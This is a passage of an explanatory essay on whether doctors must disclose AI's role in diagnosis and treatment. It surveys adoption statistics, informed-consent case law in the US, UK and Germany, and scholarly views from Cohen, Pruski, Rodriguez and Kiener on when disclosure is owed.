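# Should patients be told when AI shaped their care, and what must they be told?

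## Where AI enters care and what telling the patient can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that does work clinicians would otherwise do by eye, by judgment or by typing. Predictive AI uses patterns in past patients' data to estimate something about a new patient, such as the chance of a dangerous infection. Generative AI produces new text, such as a visit note or a reply to a patient's question. Doctors have long relied on simpler computer aids, such as automatic readings of heart tracings and warnings about drug interactions. They did so without telling patients, as the physician Ashoo (2026) points out in *Disclosure Without Control*. Lawyers, ethicists, doctors and legislators now disagree about whether patients should be told about the newer tools.

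Hospitals are adopting AI tools fast. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. Of 2,203 US hospitals, 81 percent used some kind of AI, and 77 percent used generative AI, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Hospitals with any AI used it in about nine of the sixteen ways the survey listed, so a patient who encounters one tool may well encounter several. But these figures count hospitals, so a hospital where a few doctors are trying out a tool may count the same as one where every doctor has it.

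### One patient's path through care

A hypothetical 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The hospital percentages given for each stage of his care come from Richwine and colleagues.

After a technician takes a chest X-ray, software may mark an area that looks abnormal or move the case up the queue before a radiologist opens the image. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes both uses. About 55 percent of hospitals had AI that helps interpret images. Imaging accounts for 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorized devices, according to *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (Applied Radiation Oncology, 2026). The patient sees the X-ray machine and later a report with a radiologist's name on it, but nothing in either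 would tell him about the software.

The hospital admits him with pneumonia. A model may then keep recalculating his risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the measurements in his electronic record, and alert the staff when the risk rises. He might notice that a nurse came sooner than expected or drew blood again, but he would have no way of knowing why. Seventy percent of hospitals used AI to predict how inpatients would fare.

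AI also recommended treatments in 41 percent of hospitals, usually as decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. The patient hears the advice from a doctor. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Cohen (2020), opens with a more serious example. A man with prostate cancer must choose between surgery and monitoring the tumor. His doctor recommends surgery and explains its steps, benefits and risks at length, but doesn't mention that the recommendation came from an AI system's analysis of the man's age, tumor size and other details in his record. Unless the doctor mentions the system or the man asks, he will go into surgery without knowing it exists.

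The man with pneumonia recovers and returns to the hospital's clinic for a check. The clinician may use an AI scribe, a tool that records or listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's adoption of a scribe, describes the steps. The scribe records the conversation with consent, a large language model (a system that generates text) turns the recording into a draft, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. Scribing was the most common use, at 73 percent of hospitals. Patients can notice it fairly easily, since there is a recording device in the room and the clinician may ask first. However, *Ambient AI in primary care*, an online survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, found that 14 percent used a scribe, and only 63 percent of those users routinely sought consent.

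That evening he writes to the clinic through its patient portal, the website where patients read results and message their doctors, to ask whether he can stop his tablets early. Generative AI drafted portal messages in 42 percent of hospitals. If a clinician reads, approves and sends the draft (known as human review), the reply arrives under the clinician's name and looks like any other. If he had typed his question into a chatbot on the hospital's website instead, he would probably have guessed it was software, although he might not be sure if the chat window had no label. Thirty-two percent of hospitals had patient-facing chatbots.

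A clinician stood between the software and the patient at every step except the chatbot. With autonomous AI, staff act on the system's result without a clinician interpreting the case first. Cohen's example is IDx-DR, which the FDA allowed onto the market in 2018. It is used in primary care offices, where it checks images of the eye for damage from diabetes and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. A patient might notice that no eye doctor had looked at the images, but might just as easily assume that one had.

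Patients can see the microphone and the chat window but usually not the AI tools that bear on diagnosis and treatment, so what they see is a poor guide to what affects their care.

### How many doctors use it, and what "use" means

The most quoted figure on doctors' use of AI is that 81 percent of physicians "use AI in their practices", more than double the 38 percent of 2023. It appears in the American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) and comes from the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The association, which calls AI "augmented intelligence", surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026.

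The survey's definition is looser than that. Physicians saw a list of 17 uses and ticked the ones they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 percent ticked at least one. Another 9 percent were unsure which uses their practice offered, and the association counted them too, under the label "any awareness or use". The 2023 questionnaire had no option for the unsure, so it is fairer to compare the 72 percent with 2023's 38 percent. The share still nearly doubled, though the newer list of uses was slightly longer. The unsure 9 percent also matter, because a doctor who does not know which AI tools the practice runs cannot tell a patient about them.

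Much of this use also isn't tied to any one patient. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024. A doctor who checks a guideline this way counts as a user, though the patient, as Ashoo observes, might never think of it as AI in their own care. Twenty-eight percent used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 19 percent for draft replies to portal messages, and 17 percent for help with diagnosis. The figures for notes and messages are far below those for hospitals, probably partly because a hospital can have a tool that many of its doctors don't use, and partly because the association also surveyed doctors in group and solo practices. The doctors reported their own use, and the association did not check their answers against what practices had installed. Patients report far less AI use than doctors or hospitals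 do. In June 2026, only 16 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center that a provider had ever used AI in their care.

The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability ranked first, new requirements for patient consent ranked sixth, and new requirements to disclose AI use to patients ranked last. Physicians were ranking what would increase their trust and adoption, so the low rank for disclosure does not mean that they object to telling patients.

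### Notice, consent and explanation

People who argue about "telling the patient" often have different acts in mind. Notice means telling a patient about the use of AI without asking permission. For example, the surgeon treating the man with prostate cancer could mention that software contributed to the recommendation and carry on. To request consent, the surgeon would ask whether he agrees to its use and accept a refusal. An explanation would tell him how the system reached its output or what part the output played in the advice.

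Any of these can happen without the others. A sign in a waiting room gives only notice. A patient can agree to a recording without knowing how software turns it into a note. Even a willing doctor sometimes can't explain how a system reached its result. Cohen, drawing on the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, notes that with some machine-learning systems nobody, not even the programmers, knows exactly which factors go into the result. The surgeon could still explain what part the output played in the decision, for example that the system favored surgery and the surgeon agreed after looking at the biopsy.

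The word "consent" causes a second confusion. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, point out that "consent for medical AI" can refer to valid consent to the treatment, to whether AI's role in producing a prediction or recommendation matters to the patient's decision, or to the lawful processing of personal and health data. When the man with prostate cancer agrees to an operation, he consents to treatment, which a surgeon needs whether or not AI is involved. Whether he should also have been told where the recommendation came from is a question about disclosure. Whether the hospital may pass his record to the company that runs the software is a question about data. Signing a surgical consent form does not settle the data question, and signing a privacy form does not authorize surgery. An AI scribe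 raises the data question sharply because it captures a private conversation, but it may have no bearing on which treatment he chooses. An AI surgical recommendation can matter more to that choice and raise less of a data question.

### What informed consent requires in law

In ordinary speech informed consent is a patient's agreement to care after hearing what matters to the decision. In law it is also a duty, and a doctor who breaches it can be liable. American courts had long treated an operation without any permission as battery, an unlawful touching. Only from the early 1960s, by Cohen's account, did they begin to hold doctors liable for obtaining permission without disclosing the risks and benefits. Courts now handle such claims as a kind of negligence. To win, a patient has to prove four things:

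1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard required the doctor to disclose.
2. That risk then came about.
3. The silence made a difference: with the warning, the patient, or a prudent person in the patient's position, would not have gone ahead in the same way.
4. No exception, such as an emergency, excused the failure.

A patient unharmed by treatment therefore has no claim of this kind, however much the doctor left out. Courts disagree mainly about the standard in the first element, and two cases illustrate the alternatives.

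The older case is *Natanson v. Kline*, decided by the Supreme Court of Kansas in 1960. Irma Natanson had breast cancer and, after a mastectomy in 1955, received radiation from radioactive cobalt, then a fairly new treatment. It destroyed skin, cartilage and bone in parts of her chest. She and her husband testified that the radiologist, John Kline, had not warned them of any danger. Kline testified that he knew he was taking a "calculated risk". Natanson asked the trial judge to instruct the jury that a doctor must fully disclose everything he knows that affects the patient's interests, including hazards. The judge refused, and the jury found for Kline and the hospital.

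In *Natanson v. Kline*, the Supreme Court of Kansas ordered a new trial. The jury was to decide first whether Natanson had given informed consent. If she had not, Kline was guilty of malpractice "no matter how skillfully the treatment may have been administered". But the court set a narrower duty to disclose than Natanson had asked for. A doctor had to make only the disclosures that "a reasonable medical practitioner would make under the same or similar circumstances". This is the reasonable-physician standard, and it lets the medical profession determine how much doctors must tell patients.

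Twelve years later, in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the profession could no longer set that measure. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk-typist with severe back pain. The neurosurgeon William Spence recommended a laminectomy, the removal of the rear arch of a vertebra, and did not mention that it could cause paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence put the risk of paralysis at about one percent, even without a fall, and thought it bad practice to tell patients because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed.

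The trial judge threw the case out before it reached the jury, and the D.C. Circuit reversed. The court doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and it suspected that witnesses to such a custom might be giving their own opinions. More fundamentally, a duty tied to custom would let doctors alone decide what to disclose, when the decision about treatment belongs to the patient. So the court based the duty on what the patient needs to know. A doctor must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding about the treatment. The test does not depend on what Canterbury himself would have wanted to hear. Lawyers call a fact that meets it material, and they call the rule the reasonable-patient standard.

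Cohen writes that US states were roughly evenly divided between the two standards as of 2020, and that the difference can blur in practice. Some states confine the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, which would leave most of the pneumonia patient's care outside it. Even under the patient's standard, most courts have concentrated on the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and the option of doing nothing.

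Natanson and Canterbury both complained of a physical danger in the treatment itself. Software's part in a recommendation is a different kind of fact because it concerns where the advice came from. Under the reasonable-physician standard, a duty to disclose it would depend on what reasonable doctors tell patients about their software. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the duty would depend on whether a reasonable patient would consider it important.

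Consent law is only one possible source of a duty to tell patients about AI. Some writers look to professional ethics, and several US states have begun to pass laws specific to AI. They disagree about whether patients must be told of AI's part in their care even when nothing has gone wrong and a clinician made the final decision. Those who say yes still disagree about which tools the duty covers, and about whether a brief notice is enough or patients should be able to refuse the use of AI.

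## The view that consent law rarely requires disclosure

Under US law, a doctor who uses AI to help choose a treatment and doesn't tell the patient has usually not breached the duty of informed consent. Cohen reached this conclusion in 2020, and several later writers have built on it. No court had ruled on the question, so Cohen reasoned from similar older cases, as a common-law judge would. Cohen made the best available case for a duty to disclose but found it mostly unpersuasive. The conclusion applies only to liability. Medical ethics often calls for disclosures that no court would penalize a doctor for omitting.

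### The prostate-cancer patient goes to court

Suppose the man with prostate cancer has the operation his surgeon recommended on the advice of an AI system, and the operation leaves him incontinent. He then learns about the AI system and sues.

The patient would have to show that the surgeon withheld a specific risk that the law required him to be told about. But the surgeon did warn him about incontinence and erectile dysfunction, and left out only where the advice came from. The patient would therefore have to argue that this omission hid a risk, for example that the system misjudges patients like him and recommends operations they don't need.

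He would also have to show that this risk came about. His incontinence doesn't prove that, because incontinence can also follow a well-chosen operation. He would then have to persuade the jury that he, or a prudent person in his position, would have chosen monitoring if the surgeon had mentioned the software. That is hard if the surgeon would have recommended surgery anyway. Only the last element is easy to prove, since no emergency excused the surgeon's silence.

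Cohen expects that many patients who sue would fail to prove harm and causation, even if courts required doctors to disclose their use of AI. Lawsuits could still change what doctors tell patients, because even a remote threat of liability has led medical bodies to issue practice guidelines.

### One more input to a doctor's reasoning

Most of Cohen's argument is about whether doctors must disclose AI's role at all. A doctor who recommends surgery may draw on half-remembered lectures, the habits of colleagues during training, recent journal articles and the results of the last thirty patients. The law doesn't require the doctor to tell the patient any of this, and most patients would find it odd to hear. If an AI recommendation is another such source, the doctor doesn't have to mention it either.

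Under the reasonable-physician standard, whether doctors must disclose AI use would depend on what doctors customarily disclose, but in 2020 too few used AI for a custom to exist. Cohen looked instead at simpler computer decision aids, the closest older practice, and had the impression, without data, that few doctors mentioned them to patients. The standard also tends to work against disclosing anything new, because customs form slowly.

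Customs may be starting to change. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) reports that patients rarely hear when AI contributes materially to a finding, but that several US health systems have begun adding language about AI to imaging consent. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, says surgeons should understand an AI tool well enough to explain it and should discuss the option of going without it. A patient's lawyer could cite both as evidence of what reasonable doctors now do. The evidence would be thin, because the white paper describes what surgeons should do rather than what they do, and too few health systems have added the language to establish a custom.

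Cohen thinks that even under the reasonable-patient standard, a court would reject a claim over nondisclosure if it saw the software as comparable to a journal article. That comparison is weakest for opaque systems, because a doctor can't read their reasoning and disagree with it, as they could with an article's.

Cohen tests this objection with a doctor who chooses a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Any reasonable patient would want to know that the doctor had done this, and might well choose another doctor. The doctor can't explain why the toy's answers should be right, and someone might argue that a doctor who follows an opaque AI system can't explain why its answers should be right either.

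But doctors also recommend aspirin without telling patients that they can't explain how it works, and nobody calls that a breach of informed consent. (Researchers worked out its main mechanism in the 1970s, after doctors had been recommending it for some seventy years.) Aspirin differs from the toy because there is good evidence that it works. Few doctors know the details of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and they reasonably rely on the FDA's approval instead. AI can have the same kind of support. The FDA reviewed a clinical trial with 900 participants before it allowed the eye-screening system IDx-DR onto the market.

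The comparison suggests a rule that doctors must disclose their reliance on AI only when they lack good reason to trust it. Cohen finds the rule interesting but has doubts about it. Reasonable patients might not use the same test for what they should be told. And if the aim is to make hospitals and developers test their systems, lawmakers could require testing directly instead of through consent law. A patient might also object that a doctor used a system without good reason to trust it, but that complaint is more about careless treatment than about nondisclosure.

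### Inexperienced, substituted and conflicted doctors

Some courts have required doctors to disclose facts about themselves, in addition to the usual risks and alternatives. Cohen looks to these decisions for the best arguments for a duty to disclose AI use.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after surgery on a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. She had asked the surgeon about his experience, and he said he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times, although hers was a more difficult type. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a reasonable person in her position would have considered his lack of experience material. A system like IDx-DR lets an ordinary doctor do a specialist's work, so a patient could similarly argue that the doctor is unqualified without it and should disclose this.

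Most courts hold that only facts about the procedure are material to informed consent, and that the doctor's experience is not one of them. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), Pennsylvania's highest court refused to allow an informed-consent claim even where the patient had asked about qualifications and been misled, though it suggested that a fraud claim might succeed. *Kokemoor* is also a poor match for diagnostic AI, because the surgeon's inexperience made that operation more dangerous, whereas hospitals buy diagnostic AI in the hope of making care safer.

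Two less famous cases about unfamiliar equipment may be closer to AI. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut appeals court held that a reasonable patient would want to know that her dentist was using unfamiliar equipment in an office not yet ready for business. *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012) arose from the death of a child who needed constant ventilation. The hospital let staff move the child with a machine that was there for a sales demonstration, and it failed on the way. The Utah Court of Appeals said that a hospital that authorizes unfamiliar equipment should have its own duty to obtain informed consent. Cohen says other courts have given the decision little weight, but it would fit a hospital that used an AI system before testing it on its own patients.

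If forced to argue for the patient, Cohen would use the cases about substituted surgeons. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man agreed to have his kidney stones removed by a urologist, Dr. Pirozzi, whose name was on the consent form. Pirozzi's practice decided who would operate just before each operation and did not tell patients this. Two of his partners did the surgery while he was off duty, and there were complications. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the patient could sue the partners for battery, and Pirozzi for breaking his agreement and his duty to the patient. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), a case about a hysterectomy, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that a doctor needs the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation and so exposing the patient to greater risk.

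If a court treated an AI system as another practitioner, using one without telling the patient would look like secretly substituting one practitioner for another. Battery would then be a useful claim because the patient wouldn't have to prove that an undisclosed risk came about. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania court let a patient sue for battery after a second surgeon began a back operation before the chosen one arrived. The court noted that an unauthorized operation entitles a patient to nominal damages even if it did no harm.

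But these cases are about who operated. The prostate patient got the surgeon he agreed to, and the software affected only the advice. To test whether the principle extends to advice, Cohen imagines a patient who goes to a renowned diagnostician and unknowingly gets a diagnosis from a junior colleague. A claim seems possible there, at least in states that apply consent law outside surgery. It also seems possible if a urologist secretly makes the recommendations about a woman's breast cancer. Cohen worries that such examples persuade only because they suggest incompetence, which is a separate wrong, malpractice. But the substitution may still seem wrong even if the urologist's diagnosis is competent.

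The analogy is therefore strongest where staff adopt the system's output automatically, and weak where a doctor weighs it with other evidence. Writers who think patients are owed disclosure draw the opposite conclusion from the same cases. According to *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (2025), Quebec law requires that patients be told which professional performs an intervention, but not necessarily whether that professional used AI to make the diagnosis.

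The last group of cases concerns doctors with a personal interest in a patient's treatment. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without revealing his plan to develop a cell line from its white blood cells. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their judgment. It reasoned that a reasonable patient would want to know about these interests before deciding on treatment.

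Cohen thinks *Moore* is a strained precedent for AI, even though the case is about the reasoning behind a recommendation, which AI also affects. A financial interest may lead a doctor away from what is best for the patient, while a diagnostic system is supposed to help the doctor find it. That distinction fails if a hospital installs a system to save money, knowing that it leaves care no better or even slightly worse. The nearest precedents would then be 1990s cases about payments that rewarded doctors for limiting care. A few courts allowed such claims, but they never became common.

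A hidden goal can also be hard for the doctor to discover. Cohen describes an algorithm that hospitals commonly used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients' care would cost instead of how ill they were, and because less money is spent on Black patients, it underestimated their needs. Most of the doctors relying on it could not have known this, so they could not have told patients even if the law had required it. Reviewing the algorithm before it reached the market would have been a more plausible remedy.

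In states that limit the consent duty to invasive procedures, the duty does not require doctors to disclose AI's role in most care. Cohen contrasts AI guidance in surgery with a system that identifies men at high risk of HIV, whose doctors might then offer them preventive drugs. In such a state, the duty might cover the surgical tool but not the HIV tool. The limit could also have a strange effect in the prostate case. If the software favored surgery, the patient could at least argue that the surgeon should have mentioned it, but if it favored monitoring, he might have no argument, even though the software would have influenced his care just as much.

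### When silence could still breach the duty

Cohen identifies four situations in which a claim is more plausible, though still far from certain:

- **The patient asks.** If the prostate patient asks whether software contributed to the recommendation and the surgeon falsely says no, he has a good basis for a claim. *Duttry* shows that some courts might still send him to fraud law. Few patients know enough to ask, so the exception helps few of them for now.
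- **The tool is opaque.** A recommendation that the doctor can't explain may disrupt the doctor's reasoning somewhat as a financial interest does.
- **The tool has an outsized role.** The more automatically the doctor follows it, the more it resembles a substitute doctor.
- **The tool serves another goal.** A hospital may use it to cut costs, or to pursue some other aim that conflicts with the patient's health.

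The opacity exception is hard to reconcile with the aspirin argument, which implies that a doctor may rely on something unexplained if good evidence supports it. By the end of the article, Cohen restates the exception so that the stronger claim arises when the doctor lacks good reason to believe the system's recommendations are sound, whether or not anyone can explain them. This version is better because transparency doesn't guarantee accuracy, and an opaque system can have excellent trial results.

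Evidence that a system works in general may also not apply to a particular patient. Cohen gives the example of a system that recommends breast-cancer treatment from mammograms but was trained on too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ. If the system is still better than the alternative, a doctor might reasonably keep using it but tell these patients that its advice may be less accurate for them. The doctor would then be disclosing a risk, which is much closer to what consent law already requires.

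Cohen also considers whether the law should require more disclosure than it does, using seven moral justifications for informed consent, among them patient protection, autonomy and trust. These justifications support moving the law toward disclosure when the doctor lacks good reason to trust the AI's recommendation, or when a hospital policy or an insurer's payment rule limits the doctor's freedom to reject it. The prostate patient, for example, may think he is relying on his surgeon's judgment when an insurer would refuse to pay for anything except what the software recommended.

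### Britain and Germany

British law once used the *Bolam* test, which relied on doctors' professional judgment about what to tell patients (Allen, Hannikainen, Savulescu and colleagues, 2026, *Is Consent-GPT valid?*). The UK Supreme Court changed this in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015), when it ruled for a diabetic mother whose obstetrician had not warned her about a danger of vaginal birth. Under *Montgomery*, a risk is material if it meets the reasonable-patient standard, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would likely consider it significant.

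The second test goes further than American law. Cohen imagines a patient who refuses to trust AI with his cancer because his brother died in an assembly-line accident involving AI. In the United States, his feelings would not be enough to require disclosure. He seems to have a stronger claim under *Montgomery* if his doctor knew about his brother's death.

Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, doubts that consent law generally requires doctors to disclose their use of AI. The test in *Montgomery* is whether a patient would attach significance to a risk, and a patient's dislike of AI doesn't show that the treatment carries one. Pruski isn't sure that keyhole surgery by a robot and by a human surgeon would count as different treatments if the risks were the same. So a British doctor would have to tell the patient when AI brings a material risk, but not merely because AI was used.

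The substituted-surgeon argument is weaker in Britain too. National Health Service patients have no right to a particular doctor, although private patients may have a contract with one. Patients can still expect a qualified practitioner. Pruski observes that a vet who operated on a person could face a battery claim even if the surgery went perfectly. An AI-controlled surgical robot could raise the same problem, unless the law let hospitals use approved devices without the patient's explicit agreement.

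Data protection law adds a duty that consent law lacks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Pruski explained in 2024 that when such a decision uses health data, it needs either the person's consent or a substantial public interest with safeguards. Patients must also receive meaningful information about the logic involved. An AI system that diagnosed cancer without a clinician's meaningful involvement would probably fall under these rules. Pruski thinks most current tools do not, because clinicians still contribute real judgment, but acknowledges that other scholars think the GDPR calls for disclosure even then.

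Koliou and colleagues report that legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany similarly conclude that existing law can deal with AI through familiar ideas such as material risk, reasonable alternatives and experimental use. Doctors may have to disclose more while a tool is experimental or still being adopted into standard care. On that reading, a German prostate patient would have a better claim to disclosure if the software were new than if every urology clinic used it.

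*Legal implications of AI standard of care integration on patients' informed consent* (Duffourc and Cahill, 2025) also focuses on this transition, using court cases about earlier surgical technologies as a guide. If the extra duty depends on novelty, it will fade as a tool becomes ordinary, which is when most patients will encounter the tool.

### Later scholars and the courts

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, largely agrees with Cohen. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Gerke said that current doctrine does not necessarily impose a duty to disclose AI "in most cases". Gerke makes exceptions for when a patient asks directly and when AI's role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. The second exception could be large. If a court found AI's advice material to the prostate patient's choice, there would be a duty to disclose in the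 case Cohen began with. Gerke also sees strong ethical arguments for disclosure, whatever the law requires.

Pruski calls Cohen's arguments persuasive and agrees that AI needs no new kind of consent, but still thinks British patients sometimes have a right to know AI's role in their care. Pruski bases this on *Gallardo v. Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust*, a case about what doctors told a patient after treatment. The judge wrote that a doctor who communicates badly risks losing the patient's trust and fails to respect the right to be informed. Pruski takes this to mean that the duty to inform patients involves more than listing risks.

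*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that UK and EU law entitles patients to know when AI plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment, especially where it largely replaces professional judgment. The disagreement with Pruski matters most when a tool is accurate, influential and adds no risk. Pruski would generally let a doctor use such a tool without telling the patient, while the 2026 article would have the doctor mention it. The wording of *Montgomery* favors Pruski, since it covers risks and alternatives but not the source of advice.

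Other writers worry more about how the software affects the rest of the conversation than about whether doctors mention it. Drabiak cites the scholar Schweikart's concern that a system may present a treatment plan as an absolute, with no pros and cons. A doctor who simply repeated such a plan could breach the ordinary duty to explain risks and alternatives, even without a new rule about AI. The prostate patient would have a conventional claim if the surgeon had never discussed monitoring. Christian Günther's book *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent* (2024) examines how well British and American consent law can protect patients' ability to decide according to their own circumstances and beliefs, and ends by proposing regulation.

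No court is known to have decided whether a doctor must tell a patient that AI contributed to a diagnosis or recommendation. Gerke described the case law as "limited" in October 2025. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (2026) collects medical AI disputes from around the world, including one involving a Shanghai pharmacy chain that used AI to generate 350 fake prescriptions in four days and a California class action that is one of the lawsuits over recorded visits. Neither would settle the prostate patient's claim. Cohen's conclusion is therefore still a prediction about what judges would do, and it is most likely to hold for a tool that is backed by good evidence and whose advice the doctor is free to reject.

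## The view that AI's part in a decision is something patients are owed

Cohen predicted that courts would seldom penalize a doctor for failing to mention AI, but several writers think doctors owe patients this information. One argues from the same consent law as Cohen. The others argue mostly from ethics, where a patient can have a complaint without having suffered an injury. They also differ on what a doctor would have to say, from a single sentence to a discussion of racial disparities in medicine.

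### Who or what judged the case

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a student article in the *Michigan Law Review*, is the most direct legal challenge to Cohen's conclusion. It opens with a patient waiting for MRI results. A doctor the patient trusts explains that there is no tumor and signs the report. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. No law required anyone to tell the patient about the algorithm, and if it had been wrong, nobody could have explained why.

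The complaint is that this patient trusted a doctor's reasoning but got a diagnosis shaped by software, even though nothing went wrong with the care. Rodriguez argues that consent law still assumes a human mind makes the diagnosis and could, at least in principle, explain it. So when software materially shapes a diagnosis, that is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*, whether or not the software makes care more dangerous.

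Rodriguez finds support in court cases about substituted surgeons, trainees who take part in care, and hospitals that send scans elsewhere for a reading. In these cases, courts treated the decision-maker's identity and role as important to patients' autonomy. Cohen thought the substituted-surgeon cases were a poor match for software that only gives advice. The outsourced reading is a better match, because a radiologist in another city also only gives an opinion.

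Rodriguez therefore proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, under which clinicians would have to acknowledge AI when it "crosses from background tool to meaningful participant" in a judgment about diagnosis or treatment. The rule would require only notice. Clinicians would not have to explain how the system works, patients would gain no veto over its use, and hospitals would not have to maintain a human-only route.

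But if the patient can't refuse the AI, it is less clear which decision its involvement is material to. The MRI patient could still ask whether a radiologist had examined the images independently, or pay for another reading elsewhere. Rodriguez also argues that, regardless of any such choice, patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care, which Rodriguez calls "evaluative legitimacy". A doctor would presumably owe this acknowledgment even to a patient who would do nothing differently, but that patient would struggle to prove causation, as negligence law requires. Rodriguez proposes putting the rule into practice through professional guidance, hospital governance, regulatory labels and patient decision aids, which avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on anyone winning a lawsuit.

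### One scan, two tools

Suppose the X-ray of the man with pneumonia shows a spot that might be a tumor, and his doctor orders a chest CT scan. A triage tool checks new scans for signs of an emergency and reorders the radiologist's list. A first-read tool then marks the spot, measures it and drafts an impression, "probably benign", before the radiologist opens the images. Such combinations exist. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT processed by three tools, each with its own definition of "urgent". One writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and the third needs a separate login.

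The first-read tool is easier to classify. The radiologist starts from its answer and has to find a reason to depart from it. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms toward the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were. A radiologist's signature therefore doesn't show that the software had only a minor role. Under Rodriguez's rule, the man's doctor might tell him that an AI system read the scan first and a radiologist then reviewed it.

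The triage tool is harder to classify. It seems like a background tool because it affects when the radiologist reads the scan, and the radiologist still forms an opinion of the spot without help. But Rodriguez lists triage, along with flags and first-pass impressions, as a way AI guides radiologists' attention, and a tool can't rank scans by urgency without some estimate of what they show.

One could count a tool as a participant in the decision only if the radiologist sees its output. A tool that displayed "suspected clot" would count, because the radiologist would begin with a suspicion, but one that silently reordered the list would not. This rule is easy to apply. But if the triage tool wrongly put the man's scan last and he waited a day for urgent treatment, nobody would have to tell him about the tool, even though it would have affected him more than the first-read tool did.

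### Risks the patient should be able to weigh

Rodriguez's rule would apply even to a flawless tool, whereas Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, starts from the flaws that remain in even the best opaque systems. Kiener adopts the standard view that doctors should disclose a risk when the severity and likelihood of the harm, taken together, are serious enough. Severity depends partly on the patient, since a slight paralysis of the hand is worse for a concert pianist than for most people. If care requires consent, silence about a serious enough risk makes that consent invalid. Silence can also breach a more general duty to warn, even when consent isn't required, as when a doctor prescribes a drug.

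Of the three risks Kiener discusses, the one that best fits the man with pneumonia is a mismatch between a system's assumptions and the patient's situation. Researchers examined models that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death to help doctors decide whom to admit to the hospital. Patients with asthma were rated as lower risk. This was accurate for past patients, because those with asthma routinely received treatment that kept more of them alive. But a hospital that sent an asthmatic patient home because of the prediction would be withholding the care that had made it accurate. The researchers noticed the problem in a model whose workings they could read, but it might go unnoticed in an opaque one. If the man has asthma, Kiener would want his doctor to warn him that a reassuring prediction may depend on treatment he isn't getting.

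The second risk is bias. Developers may train a system on too few patients from some group, or on records of doctors' prejudiced decisions. For example, doctors have sometimes missed heart attacks in older women, and a system that learned from their records might fail to recommend heart tests for such women.

An obvious objection is that doctors are biased too and don't have to warn patients about it. Kiener has two replies:

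- Patients already know that doctors have prejudices, but people tend to trust machines too much. Silence about a machine's bias is therefore more likely to leave patients with a false belief.
- Responsibility shifts. If a doctor's prejudice harms a patient, the patient can blame the doctor. If the software's bias does, the harm becomes a risk of the procedure, which the patient accepts by consenting. Patients should know about a risk before they take it on.

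The third risk is a cyberattack that alters the images a system receives. An attacker could change an MRI scan in ways no human eye could detect and make the system classify benign tissue as malignant with more than 99 percent confidence. Some US courts require doctors to disclose only risks "inherent" in a procedure, which would seem to exclude crimes by outsiders. Kiener answers that this risk is inherent because it exists even when the software works normally and the doctor has done nothing wrong.

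The argument needs evidence of how likely the risks are as well as how severe, and the evidence of likelihood is uneven. Kiener's evidence on cyberattacks mostly concerns attacks on hospitals and their networks, which are common, rather than altered scans. Kiener also concedes that data on mismatches are sparse, and therefore limits the conclusion to "certain circumstances". In those circumstances, though, Kiener's duty requires doctors to disclose more than Rodriguez's does. A doctor who told the man only that AI had helped to assess him would satisfy Rodriguez, but Kiener would also want the doctor to say how the AI might be wrong about him.

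### A right to refuse

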